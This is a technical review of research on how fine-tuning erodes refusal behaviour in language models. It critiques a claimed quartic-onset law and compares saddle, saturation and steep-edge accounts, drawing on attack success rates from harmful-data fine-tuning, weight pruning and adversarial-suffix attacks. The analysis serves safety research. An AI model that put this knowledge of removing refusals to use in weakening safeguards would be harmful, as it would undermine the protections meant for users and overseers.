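The central result is a lower bound on the loss. For small t, a loss that grows as t or t² is larger than one that grows as t⁴, so it also satisfies the bound. The bound would exclude a curve flatter than t⁴ at the start, such as a true threshold with no change before it. It does not limit how steep the curve becomes later. Showing that the whole collapse follows a quartic would also require an upper bound, which the paper does not prove.

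The exponent also does not explain why collapse is rapid. The introduction attributes models' leaving the safe region faster than a first-order analysis would predict to the fourth power. But early in training, fourth-power growth is slower than the first-order prediction, other things being equal. The exponent can account for a delay, but the number of steps to collapse depends on the size of γ, which nobody has measured.

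The proof also has a gap. The quadratic formula for the loss has an error proportional to the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows as t, mostly in directions outside M. The appendix therefore arrives at a bound of the form

safety loss ≥ γ²t⁴/8 − Ct³,

where C is some constant. For small enough t, the cubic term is the larger one and the right-hand side is negative, which says nothing, because a KL divergence is never negative anyway. The bound becomes informative only after t = 8C/γ² (own calculation). The expansion itself holds only up to some time t₀. The argument therefore needs a window between the two, and the paper does not show that one exists, although it states the result for all times from zero to t₀.

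A small first-order movement causes a similar problem. If c is −0.05 in the toy model, s moves slightly away from zero, then reverses and crosses zero at t = 0.1, where the safety loss is momentarily zero (own calculation). A positive lower bound can therefore hold at every early time only if the first-order part vanishes.

### Closing the gap

A different argument gives the fourth power and avoids the problem with the remainder. Suppose the first-order movement makes no reply to a safety-relevant request more or less probable at order t, so that Fg = 0, where F is the Fisher matrix. The t² term of the KL divergence is then zero. The t³ term must also be zero, because the path extends to small negative t, and a leading cubic term would make the divergence negative on one side of t = 0, which is impossible. The lowest-order term the divergence can have is therefore t⁴.

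The coefficient comes from the second-order change in the probabilities. Write the new probability of a reply y as π₀(y|x)(1 + b t² + …), where b differs from reply to reply. Then

KL = (t⁴/2) E[b²] + higher-order terms, with b = ½ ∇log π · Hg + ½ gᵀ(∇²log π)g.

The first part of b is the effect Springer and colleagues describe, in which the path bends into sensitive directions. Their conditions don't include the second part. The model's output depends non-linearly on its weights, so even movement in a straight line can change the replies at order t². Loss begins at order t⁴ unless the two parts cancel for every reply (own calculation).

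Suppose the refusal margin in the toy model is m₀ − s − aw²/2. The margin then falls by about (k + a)t²/2, so the two terms cancel if a = −k. All three published conditions still hold in that case, with ε = 0 and γ = k√λ, but the KL divergence starts at t⁸ (own calculation). The corollary is therefore false as stated and needs an extra condition that rules out cancellation. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence in a real model, so this flaw matters little in practice. When k = 0, there is no curvature coupling, but the loss still starts at t⁴ whenever a is not zero.

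This matters for defences that project each update out of the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues argue that such defences fail because curvature bends the path back into M. But if the defence removes the M component from every update, the path never enters the original M, and their drift theorem does not apply. The replies can still change through the second part of b, so the conclusion that a fixed projection delays the damage without preventing it still holds, but for a different reason from the one in the theorem.

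The paper's extension to a moving subspace is less successful. The sensitive directions rotate as the weights change, and a second appendix allows for this by subtracting a term ρt² from the drift. The paper calls its corrections constant-factor and lower-order, but this one is of the same order as the drift and could cancel it. The appendix requires γ > ρ, whereas its inequality leaves a positive drift only if γ > 2ρ (own calculation). The extension is also unnecessary for the loss as defined. That loss compares the fine-tuned model with the original, so the Fisher matrix and higher derivatives at θ₀ already determine it near the start of fine-tuning.

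### What a fourth-power law means for refusals

In the two-reply case, a KL divergence that grows as t⁴ corresponds to a refusal margin that changes only as t², because the divergence is approximately ½p(1 − p) times the square of the change in the margin. At t/2, the margin has made a quarter of the change it reaches at t, while the divergence is at a sixteenth of its value at t. The probability of complying also starts to rise as t², so an attack success rate computed from sampled replies should do the same, at least while the changes are small (own calculation).

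The approximation fails long before a model stops refusing. In the table, the model initially refuses with probability 99%, and the margin falls exactly as t². Time is relative to when the probability reaches 50% (own calculation).

| Probability of refusing | Time | Quadratic approximation to the KL divergence | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.39 | 0.0024 | 0.0031 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.028 | 0.071 |
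| 50% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 0.23 | 2.2 |

Even at 98%, the approximation is about a fifth too low, and at 50% the true divergence is six times larger than the approximation. This is because the approximation holds p(1 − p) at its starting value of 0.0099, while the factor actually rises to 0.25 at 50%.

The divergence would grow roughly as t^6.7 between the 90% and 50% points (own calculation). An exponent well above four in the visible part of a collapse would therefore not refute the theory, and an exponent of exactly four there would be hard to reconcile with it. The fourth power applies to the earliest stretch, when the model still refuses almost everything and a test that counts harmful replies would detect almost nothing.

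### Does real fine-tuning meet the conditions?

The high-dimensional geometry argument supports initial orthogonality, but it applies equally to the acceleration. If g is nearly orthogonal to M because M is tiny and nothing in particular points g towards it, then Hg should be nearly orthogonal to M for the same reason. Suppose both have the same small fraction of their length in M. The quadratic drift then overtakes the linear drift only at t = 2‖g‖/‖Hg‖, when the gradient would have changed by twice its original length (own calculation). A second-order expansion is no longer reliable at that point, so a clean fourth-power stretch would never appear.

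The theory needs to explain why the acceleration would favour the sensitive directions more than the gradient does. One possible reason is that multiplying by H stretches a vector along the directions in which the fine-tuning loss curves most sharply, and these may overlap with the directions to which refusals are most sensitive, since both belong to the same network. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure the overlap. The theorem derives drift from coupling but assumes the coupling itself, so it does not show that degradation is "structurally inevitable".

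Several rival accounts attribute the damage to first-order effects instead. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study cases where training on a few examples changes unrelated behaviour, which they call fine-tuning spillover. They prove a lower bound on the spillover for a least-squares training objective. The bound depends on the overlap between tangent spaces, which describe how outputs respond to small weight changes. Where that overlap is substantial, curvature is not needed to explain the damage.

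In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) treat the erosion of safety by harmless data as one case of a wider pattern in which further training partly undoes behaviour acquired earlier. Abilities that developers had removed from a model can return in the same way. If a general pull towards the earlier state acts from the first step, g is not orthogonal to the safety directions, and the loss initially grows as t².

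Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give the most explicit first-order formula. Their alignment score is the probability that the model produces an aligned reply, averaged over prompts. In simplified form, one training step changes the probability p for a given prompt by

Δp ≈ η p(1 − p) × (rebound force + driving force),

where η is the learning rate. The driving force measures whether the training data resembles aligned replies more than non-aligned ones. The rebound force comes from the model's existing habits and pushes against whichever kind of reply currently dominates. It is stronger when those replies are narrow, for example when a model always refuses in nearly the same words.

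Under a constant total force, the refusal margin would change at a constant rate, but the probability of refusing would still fall slowly at first. Its rate of change is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 25 times larger at 50% than at 99% (own calculation). A flat start in the probability of refusing is therefore not evidence that the path bends.

Whether the rebound force acts at first order on harmless data depends on how strongly a training step on one prompt affects the model's output on another. Huang and colleagues collect these influences in a matrix called a kernel and assume that its relative structure stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, citing earlier evidence from short full fine-tuning runs on base models. Under that assumption, harmless examples that initially had no influence on refusals would never acquire any. The kind of drift Springer and colleagues describe would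 require either that the influences change during training, or that examples with opposite effects on refusals cancel at first and then stop cancelling as the model learns some faster than others. Measuring the kernel between ordinary prompts and harmful requests at several early checkpoints would help considerably to decide between the two theories.

Real optimisers raise further doubts about whether the law holds early in training. Gradient descent in N steps of size η moves the toy safety weight by kη²N(N − 1)/2, so the first step does not move it, and the loss rises 36-fold between steps 2 and 4, compared with 16-fold in the continuous version. Random variation between batches also makes the weights wander, even if the average gradient avoids M, and the expected loss from this grows in proportion to t. AdamW, the optimiser in the warm-up experiment described earlier, can also produce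 updates that are not orthogonal to M even when the gradient is. Without a warm-up, its first step moves a weight with a gradient entry of 0.001 about as far as one with an entry of 1 (own calculation).

### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues report two kinds of experiments on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. To test for low-rank sensitivity, they estimated a separate Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, because the full one is too large to compute. They used 100 safe replies from BeaverTails, a public collection of safe and unsafe answers, and compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection. The eigenvalues fell off sharply in every layer.

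Part of that result was guaranteed, because a matrix built from 100 gradients, one per reply as in the paper's appendix, has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues. At least 3,996 of the 4,096 must therefore be zero in any model (own calculation). The steep fall among the remaining eigenvalues is more informative, but the paper does not compare it with the spectrum for ordinary text, and a network may be sensitive in only a few directions whatever the subject. The sensitivity is probably low-rank, but the experiment does not show that this is specific to safety.

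In the other experiment, Springer and colleagues used seven training sets to compare an overlap score with average harmfulness after fine-tuning, measured on a scale from 1 to 5. The score is ΔWᵀFΔW, where ΔW is the compressed weight change of a finished model, so it estimates twice the safety loss that the quadratic formula gives.

| Training data | Qwen, full fine-tuning | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full fine-tuning | Llama, LoRA |
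|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Conversation summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 mathematics problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| 100 harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

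Under full fine-tuning, the two advice datasets had overlap scores similar to those of the harmful examples, while the three benign sets scored substantially lower. This supports the idea that the direction of a weight change matters as well as its size. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reaches a compatible conclusion about general abilities, which weight changes of similar size can affect quite differently.

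The exceptions are harmless-looking datasets that damage safety, which are the cases where the theory should be most useful. The overlap score did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the benign sets, although fine-tuning on those examples did great damage to both models. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may be the cause. Fine-tuning on mathematics problems left Qwen's safety much closer to its level after fine-tuning on harmful examples than to its original level, and a low overlap score would not have predicted that either. The paper gives no correlation coefficient, so the strength of the relationship between overlap and damage is unclear.

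With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues reasonably suggest that LoRA may add new dominant directions to the weight matrices, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found, which would make the original model's Fisher matrix a poor guide. They also suggest that LoRA amplifies curvature coupling, so that a first-order score misses part of the effect. This is less convincing, because the score uses the final weight change, which already includes any bending of the path during training. The score does omit the higher-order response of the model's output, and the table of refusal probabilities shows how large that can be once a model has collapsed.

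The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk before deployment from the dataset and a precomputed Fisher matrix. As defined, the score also needs the fine-tuned weights, so it could flag a dangerous model before safety testing but not before training. More importantly for the dispute, the final weight change doesn't show whether the model followed a straight or curved path to reach it. The experiments also don't track changes over time, estimate γ, or test whether the first gradient avoided M. They provide evidence about which directions are dangerous but don't test the fourth-power law.

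### The best case for the law

The group has since softened its claims. A June 2026 abstract, listed under the title *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), describes the same framework and has Springer among its four authors. The title belongs to a paper on a different subject, so the listing is probably a mix-up. The aggregator PulseAugur also shows this title and abstract together. The February version called degradation structurally inevitable and current defences fundamentally insufficient. The new abstract describes a "quartic onset" and conditions under which fixed first-order protection "can fail", and it presents the Fisher matrix as a proxy for the degree of damage. These claims are closer to what the mathematics can support. But the abstract still calls the three conditions sufficient to guarantee degradation, which the cancelling example contradicts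 if the definitions have not changed. It mentions no measurement of the exponent, and no other published work appears to supply one.

The strongest argument for the law assumes only smoothness and that harmless training data has no first-order effect on the replies to harmful requests. Under those assumptions, the leading term of the KL divergence is of order t⁴ or higher, and it would be higher only by coincidence. This argument doesn't depend on the original corollary or the experiments. Some evidence suggests that the first-order effect of real data is close to zero. He and colleagues found that random Alpaca examples weakened Llama-2's refusals even though their gradients were almost unrelated to those of harmful examples. A bending training path would explain that, but so would oversized early steps.

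The weak point is "close to", since any remaining first-order effect dominates at the very beginning. The argument therefore needs the second-order effect to overtake it while the model is still near its starting point. Springer and colleagues regard the necessary curvature analysis as computationally prohibitive, but that seems too pessimistic for this purpose. An experimenter can approximate the vector Hg without the full matrix H by computing the fine-tuning gradient, moving the weights a tiny distance along it, computing the gradient again and dividing the difference by the distance. Estimating gᵀFg and (Hg)ᵀF(Hg) then requires only measuring how fast the log-probabilities of sampled safety replies change along g and Hg.

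The path's bending overtakes the initial push at about

t = 2 √(gᵀFg) / √((Hg)ᵀF(Hg)),

which is the 2c/k of the toy model (own calculation). If this comes out far below the training time at which refusals begin to fail, there is room for a fourth-power stretch. If it comes out above that time, curvature coupling arrives too late to explain the collapse.

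## Other shapes: exponential growth, early saturation and steep edges

Curves other than a power of training time or a threshold could also explain the published collapses. A small disturbance could grow exponentially, or safety could fall fastest at the start and then level off. The weights could also move steadily until they reach a region where safety drops steeply. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, can distort any of these curves.

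### Exponential growth near a saddle

A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the training error is zero, but the error rises in some directions and falls in others. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) uses the error x₁² − x₂², which has a saddle point at zero. With a learning rate of 1/4, each step halves x₁ and multiplies x₂ by 1.5. If x₂ starts at one millionth, it takes 29 steps to pass 0.1 but only six more to pass 1 (own calculation).

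How sudden this looks depends on the starting value of x₂. If x₂ starts at one millionth, the rise from a tenth of its final value to the whole of it takes 20% as long as the time before that rise. If it starts at one trillionth, the figure is 9% (own calculation). Under a fourth-power law, it is always 78%. Exponential growth can therefore be far more sudden than quartic growth and still be smooth. However, very long delays need extremely small starting values, and the paper calls its introductory examples "un-natural". Random variation between batches also shortens the delay, by about 17 steps if it raises x₂ from a millionth to a thousandth (own calculation).

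The evidence for this mechanism comes from networks trained from scratch. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) studies simplified networks with very small initial weights, which start close to a saddle at zero. The networks leave this saddle along a path on which they behave as if each layer had one unit, then approach another saddle. The training error plateaus at each saddle. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reduces the first escape in more realistic networks to the growth of a single signal.

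An aligned model does not start with tiny weights, and its error on the new task usually falls from the first steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost finished learning the insecure-code task before its alignment measurably declined, so the model as a whole was not stuck on a plateau. One safety-relevant component could still grow exponentially while the model learns the task in other directions, as in the two-weight model in the previous section after its fourth-power start. None of the papers discussed here measured such growth in an aligned model.

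LoRA also introduces a saddle point where both of its matrices, A and B, are zero. The gradient for each matrix is proportional to the other matrix, so neither would change if both started at zero. Standard LoRA avoids this by starting only B at zero. If A and B are single numbers and the gradient on their product stays constant, the product grows linearly at first and exponentially later (own calculation). A long initial period with little change would require A to start much smaller than usual.

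An exponential rise in harmful replies can also occur without a saddle. If the refusal margin falls at a constant rate, the probability of complying grows exponentially while it is small. Reinforcement learning can produce a steeper rise, because the model has to produce a harmful answer before training can reward it. In the simplest case, with two possible replies and plain gradient steps on the average reward, the probability p of a harmful reply grows at a rate proportional to p²(1 − p)². The rise from 1% to 10% then takes about seven times as long as the rise from 10% to 50% (own calculation). This pattern resembles the late rise that Eshuijs and colleagues saw in one of their Qwen models.

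### Early saturation

The opposite shape has no calm period at the start. If something pulls the model towards its state before alignment, and the pull weakens in proportion to the remaining distance, damage follows 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ sets the time scale. Damage grows fastest at the first step and reaches 63% of its final level at t = τ.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue for such a pull using data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it by giving likely text short codes. They treat a language model as a compressor fitted to three datasets together: a very large pre-training set, a much smaller alignment set and a still smaller set of new data. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible token sequences, cut off at a depth that depends on the model's size. They prove that, as the new dataset grows, compression of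 the alignment set changes about k times as fast as compression of the pre-training set, where the pre-training set is k times as large as the alignment set. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more.

The theorem does not support the conclusion that alignment gets worse. The compression rate is a code length, so lower is better, and the "normalised" rate is a constant minus that length. In the theorem, this normalised rate rises for both datasets, which means that compression improves, but the paper interprets the rise as a loss. The proof also drops a term for the pre-training set that is about as large as the one it keeps. With that term restored, the pre-training set compresses slightly worse and the alignment set better, the reverse of the intended result (own calculation). This happens because the theorem assumes that the new data are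 statistically independent of the alignment data rather than opposed to them.

Even if corrected, the theorem would not give a curve over training time, because it compares ideal compressors for datasets of different sizes and does not model gradient steps. Ji and colleagues point out a different weakness, which is that they assume the probabilities in each tree follow a Pareto distribution, where a few sequences are far more common than the rest.

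Their experiments are better evidence. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones, and had another model score the safety of the replies. Safety fell quickly with a small number of unsafe examples, then more slowly. The models trained on the largest number of safe examples began with the best scores but fell faster and ended with the worst. Some of that faster fall is to be expected because they had further to fall, but that would not explain why they ended up lower. Larger Qwen models also fell faster at first and more slowly later.

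The results support a levelling off, but the smallest unsafe dataset had 100 examples, so they can't rule out a short delay before damage began. The runs on harmless data described earlier have the same limitation, because most of the damage came before the first test at step 10. Those runs are still the closest match to early saturation among the published results on refusals.

A general pull away from alignment would also explain why harmless data can damage safety so much. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, choosing the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety lowered the attack success rate from 83.0% to 54.2% in one setting. Most of the damage therefore did not depend on the conflict, although the final scores don't measure when the damage occurred.

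*Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) compared the refusal direction before and during instruction tuning in three models. This is a direction in a model's internal activations that is closely tied to whether the model refuses. It turned gradually throughout tuning, with the largest shift early, for example after one epoch. The paper measured the turn by the cosine of the angle, which barely changes for small turns. If the direction turned at a constant rate, the cosine would fall slowly at first and then faster, so a large early fall suggests that the turning slowed down (own calculation). But a first measurement after a full epoch could miss an initial delay of many steps.

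*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10 artificial harmful examples, using LoRA and ReFT, which trains small edits to the activations. As training went on, harmful requests activated the original refusal directions less, the directions moved steadily away from where they started, and the attack success rate rose. The paper describes internal drift and behaviour as tightly coupled. This is evidence against internal drift building up long before behaviour changes, at least for harmful data.

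### Steep edges in weight space

Safety could also collapse because the model's weights cross a steep edge. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such edges by moving the weights of four open chat models in random directions, without training them. They scaled each direction so that its component in each layer was as long as that layer's weights. They then moved the model by up to half that length and tested it on 80 AdvBench requests at each step. Safety hardly changed near the original model, in a region they call a safety basin, but further away there was a "sharp, step-like drop".

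*AsFT* (2025) formally defines a "basin" as the region, within set limits, where the attack success rate stays below a chosen threshold. A smooth bowl also has such a region, so the word "basin" does not by itself imply a steep edge.

The steepness that Peng and colleagues saw also comes partly from how they measured it. With 20 steps per axis, they tested points about 0.05 apart. Llama-2-7B-Chat already wrote a fluent guide to computer viruses at −0.25, so this spacing was at least a fifth of the distance to the edge on that side (own calculation). They also used near-deterministic decoding, which makes a gradual loss of refusal margin appear as a jump. A second judge, Llama Guard 2, gave a similar shape, but it scored the same kind of finished replies.

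Peng and colleagues contrast the basin with exam performance, which declined gradually along the same kind of path. This difference could arise without a special edge in the model. An aligned model refuses nearly all harmful requests by a wide margin, so small changes to the model don't flip any of those refusals. Some of its exam answers are barely right and others barely wrong, so small changes affect the score immediately.

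Random directions are also a poor guide to fine-tuning. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 in each weight. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10 harmful examples and raised its attack success rate on the 520 AdvBench requests to 85.2%. They followed the settings of Qi and colleagues, under which this takes 5 steps and the optimiser moves each weight by roughly 0.00025 at most. That is a twelfth of the standard deviation of the noise in the Qwen test (own calculation). The models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that harmful training leaves the basin over a much shorter distance than a random direction does.

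The Qwen paper also derives a guaranteed minimum safety score from the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights. If its bound has the usual form for such arguments, the guaranteed score falls from 0.9 to 0.5 once that distance reaches about 0.004. Changing each of 7 billion weights by less than a ten-millionth is enough to produce that distance (own calculation), so the guarantee would run out during the first step of ordinary fine-tuning.

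To convert an edge in weight space into a curve over time, we need to know how fast the model moves. If the edge begins at distance R and has width w, then

time to cross the edge ÷ time to reach it = (w/R) × (average speed before the edge ÷ average speed across it).

If the edge is a fifth as wide as the distance to it, the ratio of crossing time to approach time is 0.2 at constant speed. The ratio is 0.1 if distance grows as the square of training time, and 0.44 if it grows as the square root, as in a random walk. A slope as wide as the basin could also produce a sudden onset, with a ratio of 0.05, but only if the model crossed it 20 times as fast as it approached it (own calculation). If training slows to a stop before the edge, no collapse occurs.

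Peng and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs on 100 harmful examples and plotted how far the model had moved between its starting and final weights. Each epoch took it further from the start, but five points are too few to show how fast it crossed an edge. The surface in their plot also shows the safety of blended weights, not of the checkpoints. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the attack success rate against Llama-2 stayed near zero. They attribute this to the model staying inside the basin, which is plausible, although training on refusals would also increase the margins directly.

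### The pruning result

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, tested safety by setting selected weights in two Llama-2 chat models to zero. They estimated each weight's importance by multiplying its value by the gradient of the error on a set of refusals, then did the same for ordinary instructions. They set to zero the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for ordinary instructions. The table shows some of their results. An adversarial suffix is a string added to a request to make the model comply.

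| Model | Weights removed | Attack success rate | With adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 0.46% | 6% | 94% |
| 7 billion weights | 0.94% | 21% | 97% |
| 7 billion weights | 2.03% | 81% | 97% |
| 7 billion weights | 2.41% | 92% | 97% |
| 13 billion weights | 0.53% | 13% | 84% |
| 13 billion weights | 0.93% | 16% | 92% |
| 13 billion weights | 1.46% | 86% | 98% |
| 13 billion weights | 2.15% | 98% | 97% |

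The rise is steep, especially in the larger model, but the table does not establish a threshold. The smaller model had already lost some refusals with 0.46% of its weights removed, and the table has no entries for it between 0.94% and 2.03%. The suffixes had no effect on the larger model before pruning but succeeded 84% of the time once 0.53% of its weights were removed, so the apparent edge depends on the test. Wei and colleagues also changed the selection rule between rows, so a larger set of removed weights does not necessarily include a smaller one.

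Springer and colleagues cite this work as evidence of threshold effects, but it does not show a threshold in training time. Pruning sets weights to zero in one operation. Zeroing even 3% of the weights, if they are of average size, changes the weight vector by about 17% of its norm (own calculation). Fine-tuning for a few steps changes the weight vector much less and spreads the change over nearly all the weights.

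Another experiment in the same paper further weakens the link to fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model on ordinary Alpaca examples while freezing its most safety-relevant weights. With 100 examples, the attack success rate was 94% whether they froze none of the weights or 48% of them, and freezing 67% lowered it only to 89%. Fine-tuning can evidently remove refusals without changing the weights that matter most under pruning, so a steep edge found by pruning need not appear during fine-tuning. He and colleagues measured an attack success rate of only 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, which is another sign that results depend heavily on the training and test settings.

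### How the optimiser changes the curve

The theory of Springer and colleagues assumes plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a small gradient moves slowly. The warm-up experiment and the fine-tuning by Peng and colleagues used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. Apart from a small correction that shrinks the weights, Adam changes each weight by approximately

−η m/√v,

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If the gradient is steady, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η per step however small the gradient is.

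Adam can hide exponential growth. In the saddle example, plain gradient descent moves x₂ slowly because its gradient is tiny, but Adam would move it at nearly full speed from the first step. The fourth-power law may not hold under Adam for the same reason. In the two-weight model, the safety weight would move at close to full speed from the second step, so safety loss would grow roughly as t² instead of t⁴ (own calculation). The change in exponent may be smaller in practice, because real gradients vary between batches, which increases v and slows weights whose average gradient is small. Even so, an experiment with AdamW is not a clean test of a law derived for gradient flow.

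Adam responds differently to falling and rising gradients. With its usual settings, v averages over about 1,000 steps, which is longer than most of the runs discussed here. If the gradient shrinks as the model learns the task, v stays high and the steps become smaller, which produces early saturation. If the gradient grows suddenly, v grows with it and keeps the steps from becoming much larger than η, so Adam tends to soften a late acceleration. At the start of training, Adam can make the change sharper because its first steps are full-sized, which would explain why a warm-up protected the models trained on harmless data.

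Warm-up can also make damage appear to follow the quartic law. While the learning rate climbs, training time t grows as the square of the number of steps. Damage that grows as t², as expected when the first gradient already affects safety, therefore grows as the fourth power of the number of steps (own calculation). An experimenter who plots damage against steps could mistake this for evidence of curvature coupling.

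A learning rate that is too high can cause exponential growth by itself. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from a minimum by 1 − ηλ. If ηλ is 2.1, the weights swing from one side of the minimum to the other, and the distance doubles about every seven steps. At half that learning rate, the distance shrinks almost to nothing after one step (own calculation). Lowering the learning rate enough removes this instability, but it only slows growth away from a saddle. Such swings could be the unstable updates that Qi and colleagues suspected in their runs on harmless data, but tests at the end of training could not reveal them.

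## Telling the curves apart, tried on published figures

The candidate curves differ most clearly on a log-log plot, which shows the logarithm of the damage against the logarithm of training time. If damage D follows A·tᵖ, then

log D = log A + p log t,

so the points lie on a straight line with slope p. Two checkpoints are enough for a rough estimate, p = log(D₂/D₁) / log(t₂/t₁). Exponential growth curves upwards on this plot but becomes a straight line if only the damage axis is logarithmic.

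### What each curve predicts

The slopes of 4 and 2 for the KL divergence come from Springer and colleagues. I calculated the other entries from the definitions of the curves. All of them apply early in training, while most replies are still refusals.

| Candidate | KL divergence, log-log plot | Share of harmful replies, with sampling | KL at the same step with half the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
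| Quartic law | Slope 4 | Slope 2 | One sixteenth |
| First gradient already affects safety | Slope 2 | Slope 1 | One quarter |
| Exponential growth | Slope keeps rising | Slope keeps rising | Growth since the start falls to its square root |
| Early saturation of the refusal margin | Slope 2, falling to 0 | Slope 1, falling to 0 | One quarter at first, later almost unchanged |
| Steep edge | Very steep at the edge, then flat | Same | Model may not have reached the edge |
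| Jump | No intermediate values | No intermediate values | All or nothing |

As explained earlier, the slopes for sampled replies are half those for the divergence, and greedy decoding gives no fixed slope.

A real model would probably show a slope between 2 and 4. If the first gradient has a small effect on safety and the path then bends, the slope climbs from 2 to 4 and equals 3 when the gradient and the bend have effects of the same size. The climb is slow, because going from 2.2 to 3.8 takes nine times as much training if the two effects change the replies in unrelated ways, and 81 times as much if they push in the same direction (own calculation). A measured slope of 3 would therefore not refute either account.

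### The learning-rate test

Suppose the attack success rate goes from 5% at step 7 to 85% at step 8. If the learning rate is halved, a smooth onset takes twice as many steps, so the rise runs from step 14 to step 16, with an intermediate value at step 15. If the whole rise still happens in one step, the learning rate can be halved again. A rise that fits into a single step at every learning rate comes from the measure or from a true discontinuity.

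The comparison should keep the training data the same. Simply doubling the number of steps would use new examples or repeat old ones in a different order. Showing the model each batch twice in a row avoids this, because both runs have seen the same batches at the same training time. The two curves should coincide when plotted against training time.

If they don't, the way they differ can help distinguish steady drift in the weights from random wandering caused by variation between batches. At a given training time, halving the learning rate halves the wandering's contribution to the KL divergence but leaves the drift's contribution unchanged (own calculation). AdamW complicates the test because its running averages cover a fixed number of steps, so halving the learning rate also halves the training time they cover.

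The warm-up experiment described earlier was close to such a test, and its results did not fit the smooth account, at least for harmless data at ordinary learning rates.

Schreiber and Goldstein's figures allow a second, much cruder test. When they trained GPT-4o on insecure code at 0.03 of the original learning rate, the gap in alignment score between the insecure-code and secure-code versions was 0.56 points, compared with 2.38 at the full rate. If the number of steps was the same, the slower run covered 3% of the training time, measured as learning rate times steps. The gap would then have been 0.07 points if it grew in proportion to training time, and 0.002 if it grew with the square. The observed values give an average exponent of 0.4 (own calculation). An appendix puts the full-rate gap at 13.4 percentage points, or 1.34 points on the same scale, which would lower the exponent further.

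Nearly a quarter of the final gap was therefore present after 3% of the training time. That is hard to reconcile with a late onset, but it fits a fourth-power rise that levelled off very early. With only two runs and no checkpoints, we also can't rule out that the larger steps took the model along a different path.

### Four curves through the GPT-3.5 figures

The identity-shifting attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo looks at first like direct support for the quartic law. The harmfulness rates that Qi and colleagues reported for epochs 3 and 5, 7.3% and 49.1%, give an apparent exponent of

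log(49.1/7.3) / log(5/3) ≈ 3.7.

Between epochs 5 and 10, when the rate reached 87.3%, the exponent is only 0.8.

The rates correspond to 24, 162 and 288 of 330 requests. The logarithm of a share p measured on n requests has a standard error of about √((1 − p)/(np)), which gives 95% margins of ±0.8 for the first exponent and ±0.2 for the second (own calculation). These margins cover only the choice of test requests, and a repeated run could easily differ by more. If a repeated run had produced 14.5% at epoch 3, twice the published rate, the first exponent would have been 2.4.

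The main problem is that the law concerns the KL divergence, while 3.7 is an exponent for the harmfulness rate. Converting one into the other requires probabilities that nobody published. If each request flips completely from refusal to compliance and every flip adds the same amount to the divergence, the exponent stays at 3.7. If instead all requests share the same probability of compliance, the exponent for the divergence is 4.4 when that probability starts at 0.1% and 5.1 when it starts at 1% (own calculation).

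The number of steps inside OpenAI's system is also unknown, but it cancels out of the ratio if the number per epoch is constant. The learning-rate schedule is unknown too, and it can change the exponent. With a linear warm-up through the first five epochs, for example, the exponent in training time would be 1.9.

Even if we accept the figures, three points are too few to identify the curve. The table shows four curves, each with two parameters chosen to match the results at epochs 3 and 5 (own calculation).

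| Curve | Epoch 0 | Epoch 1 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 3.7 | 0% | 0.1% | 21% | Over 100% |
| Exponential | 0.4% | 1.1% | 19% | Over 100% |
| Logistic | 0.2% | 0.6% | 22% | 99.8% |
| Nothing until epoch 2.65, then a straight line | 0% | 0% | 28% | Over 100% |
| Observed | 0% | Not in the results table | Not tested | 87.3% |

The logistic curve, the most instructive of these, describes a refusal margin that falls at a constant rate from the first step. It predicts 0.6 harmful replies among 330 before training, and Qi and colleagues observed none. The steep rise between epochs 3 and 5 therefore needs no second-order explanation, such as a bending path or an accelerating change in the margin.

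Qi and colleagues also trained for one epoch, but that result would probably not show which curve is right. The exponential curve predicts between three and four harmful replies, the logistic curve two, and the others none or almost none. A test at epoch 4 would have distinguished the delayed straight line from the other three curves, but not those three from one another, because the margin of error with 330 requests is about 4 percentage points.

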